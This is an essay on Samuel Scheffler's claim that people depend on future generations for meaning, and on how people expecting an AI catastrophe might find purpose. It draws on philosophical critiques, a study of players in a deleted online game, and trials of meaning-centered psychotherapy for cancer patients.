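Some people who expect an AI catastrophe feel more lost than frightened. They had planned to write novels or build a company, and they no longer see why they should. Kaj Sotala gave a similar example when he objected to Yudkowsky's methods of staying sane. In his example, someone may have found meaning in the idea that they would leave a mark on a world that outlasted them. If the world won't outlast them, this person needs to know what to do as well as what not to do.

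Yudkowsky offered "Stay still, die quietly" as a base plan. He said it was better than going crazy, and that anyone who thought of a better plan could switch to it. This didn't answer Sotala, who was asking for a better plan. Other readers suggested putting some effort into saving the world, or contributing to something larger than oneself, which exists until the end even if not afterward. One thought that helping people now is morally equivalent to helping people after one's death, and suspected that helping later seems special only because of a false sense of personal immortality.

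The philosopher Samuel Scheffler would disagree. He thinks people depend on those who come after them far more than they realize.

### Two ways for humanity to end

In *The Afterlife*, lectures that became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks what would happen if people lost confidence in this. In his doomsday case, you live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He takes a second case, infertility, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. No one has to die early, but the people now alive are the last.

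Scheffler predicts that few people would be indifferent to the asteroid, even though they would never experience it. He also thinks few would weigh the end of all joy against the end of all suffering before deciding whether to be upset. He expects people to lose interest in work whose results come late or benefit many people over a long time, such as cancer research or making buildings safer in earthquakes. Fewer would want children, some would stop writing books because there would soon be no readers, and others would stop keeping up traditions that were about to disappear.

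James imagines a wider loss in the novel. People become so apathetic that the government opens pornography shops to keep them interested in sex, and they lavish attention on dolls and pets. The main character still tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but seldom succeeds. Scheffler is less sure that the loss would extend this far, but he finds it plausible because people think of such pleasures as part of a good life, and they may think of a life as one link in a long chain of generations.

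He expects a few things to keep their importance, such as relief from severe pain. People would still want friends, perhaps more than before, though friendships also depend on shared interests that might fade. A hotel in Monopoly never mattered outside the game, so the end of humanity can't make it matter less. But people often play games to get away from more serious concerns, and might not enjoy them if nothing else seemed serious.

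Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis and most people carry on happily. He thinks that if people learned nobody else would ever be born, they would see it as a catastrophe, even though nobody would die any sooner. The only difference would be that people they would never have met would not exist. He concludes that, in some respects, the future existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

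He mainly means that we could not go on caring about our activities without future people, although we can go on caring about them while knowing that we will die. He writes in a short piece for NYU Law that "virtually everyone depends on the future existence of strangers."

Scheffler considers two simpler explanations. One is that people in the infertility case are in shock because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. He doubts that people who had always known they were the last people would be any more confident that their activities were worthwhile. The other is that people in the infertility case would fear growing old with nobody to look after them. He asks readers to imagine that robots would provide all the care these people needed, and thinks the prospect would still be terrible.

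### Needing strangers without loving them

Scheffler's claim that we need future people doesn't fit neatly into either partial or impartial concern. This need isn't partial in the ordinary sense, because people who have never been born can't be anyone's friends, and it isn't impartial, because we don't arrive at it by adding up everyone's welfare. A novelist, for example, needs readers she will never meet, but she doesn't have to be especially generous toward them.

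Concern for particular people matters too. Scheffler observes that most people hope some of those they love will outlive them. One reason is rather selfish, since whoever dies first is spared the grief. Another is that people feel more at home in a future that contains someone who remembers them. Scheffler compares such a future to a party one has to leave early, rather than a gathering of strangers. In an AI catastrophe, parents would lose this comfort as well as their children.

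Impartial altruists can care about the future without Scheffler's argument. Cholbi (2015) argues that people who judge everything by its consequences have equally strong reasons to want humanity to continue. But Scheffler's argument may help someone who can't feel anything about 10^16 possible lives to care about the future. A music teacher who hopes that her pupils will one day teach others already has a stake in the distant future.

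### Apples and oranges

Hiller (2023) argues in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that the comparison between strangers and ourselves is flawed. He imagines someone crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Suppose having both fruits is worth 110 to the traveler, having only one is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because the traveler dies. If the apples go bad first, the traveler loses 10. If the oranges then go bad too, the traveler loses 100. This doesn't show that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples, because the figures would be reversed if the oranges had gone bad first.

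Scheffler asks how people, who already know they will die, would feel about losing future generations as well. Hiller thinks a fair test would also ask whether they would rather live indefinitely with no new generations, or die at the usual age and have humanity continue. He suspects that many, if not most, would choose to live on.

Scheffler takes it for granted that people accept their own mortality, but many rationalists probably regard the death of everyone now alive as a catastrophe. Ruby had hoped that science would let him live for thousands of years, and Bostrom compares humanity to a patient who is already dying. For people who think this way, superintelligence threatens both their own future and humanity's.

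Scheffler also offers a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the last person on Earth. He would choose to die sooner without hesitating, but he admits this is largely because he wouldn't want to live alone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a better version, in which humanity dies out at the moment of your own death in old age. Anyone who would still give up some years to prevent this can't be doing it to avoid loneliness. Kolodny's version also avoids the problem with the fruit because it involves giving up some of one good for the other. But the answer may depend on the number of years, since someone who would give up ten for humanity might not give up a thousand.

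Kolodny's published reply is about another part of the book. According to NYU Law's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler also believes that living forever would undermine what people value, so for life to matter we must die and others must live. Kolodny (2013), in *That I Should Die and Others Live*, points out that this makes the fear of death odd. If endless life would be worthless, someone who dreads ceasing to exist isn't simply dreading the loss of something good. An AI catastrophe raises no such puzzle for most people, because it would kill them decades early. A woman of 30 can regret losing the next 50 years whether or not she would want to live forever.

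### How far ahead meaning has to reach

In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the breakup is billions of years away. But if the end of humanity in 50 years would make homework pointless, it is hard to say why an end in a billion years wouldn't. Scheffler admits he can't really justify the difference. He thinks people need humanity to last a long time, but not forever, and don't know how to fit billions of years into their thinking.

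In *The Significance of Doomsday*, Susan Wolf (2013) agrees with Samuel Scheffler that confidence in humanity's future plays an "enormous" part in how people understand their activities. But she questions whether people would be right to give up without it. In *Annie Hall*, young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe will eventually end. If he is wrong to give up, Wolf thinks people facing a nearer end might be wrong to give up too, and might come to see this once the first shock had passed. They would still have one another to comfort and care for, which could give them a reason to make music or tend a garden.

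In his Boston Review review of Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, Mark Johnston compares Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Suppose each generation's lives are worthwhile only if the next generation's are. Humanity will end someday, and the last generation's lives won't be worthwhile because no generation will follow it. Then neither will the lives of the generation before it, and so on back to ours. Scheffler doesn't have to accept this premise for everything people value, but to avoid the conclusion he needs some things to be worthwhile in themselves.

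Thomas Nagel had made a similar point in "The Absurd" (1971), in reply to the common claim that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He argues that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. Nor would living longer help, he says, since a life that is absurd at 70 years would be infinitely absurd if it went on forever. He also thinks that justifications have to end somewhere, and that they usually end within a life. Nobody needs a further purpose to take an aspirin for a headache or to pull a child's hand away from a hot stove.

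Nagel's argument works well against the idea that only permanent things matter, but less well against Scheffler, who doesn't require permanence. A bridge, for example, can be worth building even if it won't last forever, but only if it lasts long enough for someone to cross it.

Harry Frankfurt thought Scheffler had underestimated how much people value for its own sake. Oxford University Press's study guide to his reply, *How the Afterlife Matters*, gives music, friendship and creative activity as his examples. He thought painting and writing novels would keep their importance without a future audience, and that people would react to the end of humanity in very different ways. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, likewise argues that value and meaning could survive both of Scheffler's cases.

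Even cancer research might keep more of its point than Scheffler suggests. Suppose the asteroid arrives in 40 years and scientists could find a cure in ten. About ten million people die of cancer each year, so the cure would prevent about 300 million deaths in the remaining 30 years. Those patients would gain years with their families, and a doctor who thinks such years are worth having today should still think so then.

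Scheffler separates whether people would stop caring from whether they would be right to stop. If the infertility case made a historian lose interest in the Bulgarian army, he might be making a mistake, as a depressed person does, or he might have discovered that his work had depended on humanity having a future. Scheffler leans toward the second explanation for projects with distant goals but is undecided about purely intellectual work.

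He also imagines a drug that would make people falsely believe humanity had a future. Their work would seem important again, but he thinks that before taking the drug they would regard that impression as mistaken. Sarah, who wants to delude herself about the long future so that she can share her friends' hopes, might take it anyway. Her friends' happiness would be real, and she might not care whether her own confidence was justified.

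### A world that was about to disappear

Nobody seems to have tested Scheffler's prediction directly, so everyone in this debate is partly guessing what people would do. Schubert and colleagues asked people how bad a catastrophe would be if it only made humans sterile, but they didn't ask how people would live afterward.

The nearest thing to an experiment comes from a computer game. From December 2011 to February 2012, a Korean company tested ArcheAge, a fantasy game in which thousands of players share one world, and then deleted every character and all their possessions. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, analyzed about 275 million records from 81,174 players. The title reverses a saying often credited to Martin Luther, that he would plant an apple tree even if the world were ending tomorrow.

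On their last day, players who stayed to the end were less likely than usual to finish quests or raise their characters' abilities, but they sent more messages, formed more groups and exchanged more items. Conversation in the group channels didn't get sadder, and in one of them it grew happier over the 11 weeks. Attacks on players of the same race, which the game punishes as murder, made up a growing share of the fighting toward the end, but only 334 players committed any in the last two weeks.

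Players who quit earlier, while the game world went on without them, also stopped improving their characters on their last day. So players seem to have given up self-improvement because their own time in the game was over, whether or not other people would carry on. This doesn't seem to support Scheffler, who predicts a difference between the two situations. Those who quit early were more likely to attack others than those who stayed until the end, but they may already have been bored or annoyed with the game.

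Kang and colleagues acknowledge that no humans died when the test ended, and that three earlier tests may have taught some players what to expect. Raising a character's level mainly benefits that character, so it resembles studying for an exam more than curing cancer. The student who stopped going to lectures because AI might kill everyone made a similar choice, and he might have done the same if he alone had expected to die.

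A study from Hong Kong also suggests that people turn to those they know when something is ending. In 1999 Helene Fung, Laura Carstensen and Amy Lutz reported who people there preferred to spend free time with before and after Britain handed the city back to China in 1997. A year before the handover, older people preferred familiar company more than younger people did. Shortly before it, younger people preferred familiar company too, and a year after it the age difference had returned. Residents shared the feeling that an era was ending, although the city wasn't about to be destroyed, and they didn't react with general apathy.

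### What changes when the threat is AI

The people in Scheffler's cases know the end is coming, but hardly anyone is certain of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a cancer researcher's approach has a 5% chance of producing a treatment in 20 years. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone before then, her chance of success falls to 3.5%. She has already accepted a 95% chance of failure, so this drop alone shouldn't make her give up. If she put the chance of catastrophe at 95%, her chance of success would be only 0.25%, and she would be much closer to Scheffler's doomsday case.

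AI also threatens her project if all goes well, because it might find the treatment first. Her work would matter most if AI advanced slowly. Some of the lost purpose that people attribute to doom may come from the prospect of AI going well, which would leave them alive but with less to do.

In Scheffler's cases, people also live out their natural lives, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. A worried person can use the infertility case to find out whether they are troubled by those deaths or by the loss of future generations. Suppose the mother learned that AI would leave her family and everyone else alive to a healthy old age, but nobody would ever be born again. She would probably be very relieved about her son, although she might grieve that he would never have children. A composer who writes for posterity might feel hardly any relief.

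Scheffler briefly considers whether people would be consoled if another kind of person replaced humanity. He thinks they might be, depending on what the new beings were like and how their history was connected with ours, but he doubts that this would seem as good as human survival. His view differs from that of the effective altruist who sees no obvious reason to prefer a human future to one of happy AIs.

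The table sorts a few activities by how much of their point would remain.

| Activity | If the end is certain, as in Scheffler's cases | If an AI catastrophe is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer research | Can help patients until the end, but nobody afterward | Pays off if people survive and AI doesn't find the cure first |
| Raising a child | The years together may still be good, but the child has no descendants to hope for | The years together keep their value; preparing for adulthood is a gamble |
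| Music | Playing and listening may still be worthwhile; writing for posterity isn't | Much the same, except that there may be a posterity |
| A meal with friends | Probably matters as much as before, or more | Matters as much as before, unless fear spoils it |
| Preventing the catastrophe | Impossible | May matter more than any other work |

The last row shows the biggest difference. Nobody in Scheffler's doomsday case can stop the asteroid, but people who fear AI can try to make it safer, and many of them feel a strong sense of purpose when they first hear the arguments. That doesn't help people who lack suitable skills or have burned out. For them, the meal and the music may be a better answer to Sotala than any plan to save the world. For parents, putting a child to bed is worthwhile whatever happens, but much of what they teach is meant for the child's future.

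### Therapy for people with little time left

People with advanced cancer often have to find meaning in a short future. William Breitbart, a psychiatrist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, developed meaning-centered psychotherapy for them. He based it on the work of Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived Nazi concentration camps and believed that people can find meaning even in suffering they can't avoid. Over seven or eight sessions, patients discuss where they come from and what they will leave behind, their attitude toward things they can't change, what they have created or taken responsibility for, and what they experience through love, beauty and humor.

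Breitbart and his colleagues have compared the therapy with other kinds of help in several randomized trials.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual sessions, 2012 | 120 | Massage | Better quality of life and spiritual well-being right after treatment; no clear advantage two months later |
| Group sessions, 2015 | 253 | Supportive group therapy | Better quality of life, less depression and hopelessness; no difference in anxiety |
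| Individual sessions, 2018 | 321 | Supportive therapy, or enhanced usual care | Better quality of life and a stronger sense of meaning than either; less anxiety than with usual care |

The effects were small to medium. In the 2018 trial, the largest advantage over usual care was about a third of a standard deviation, somewhat less than in the British trial of acceptance therapy for motor neuron disease. Many patients also became too ill to continue or dropped out for other reasons. In the 2012 trial, only 67 of the 120 completed the assessment two months after treatment.

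Still, two of these trials compared the therapy with another talking therapy, so its benefits probably didn't come only from spending time with a sympathetic person. They give some reason to think people can strengthen their sense of meaning when they don't have long to live, which counts against the idea that a short future must make everything seem pointless.

But these patients could count on the world to go on without them. The therapy asks them to think about their legacy, and a dying father may find comfort in recording stories for his daughter to hear when she is grown. A father who expects AI to kill them both can't take comfort in this in the same way. Some patients also believed in an afterlife, and "spiritual well-being" in these trials included the comfort people take from faith. Most rationalists who expect a catastrophe don't believe in an afterlife or expect humanity to outlive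 them.

The trials didn't test the parts of the therapy separately, so nobody knows how well it would work without the legacy, but the other parts depend much less on the future. A healthy person who fears AI can do things that many of the patients were too ill to do, and may well live for decades. A therapist could keep the recording exercise and suggest that the father play the stories to his daughter now.
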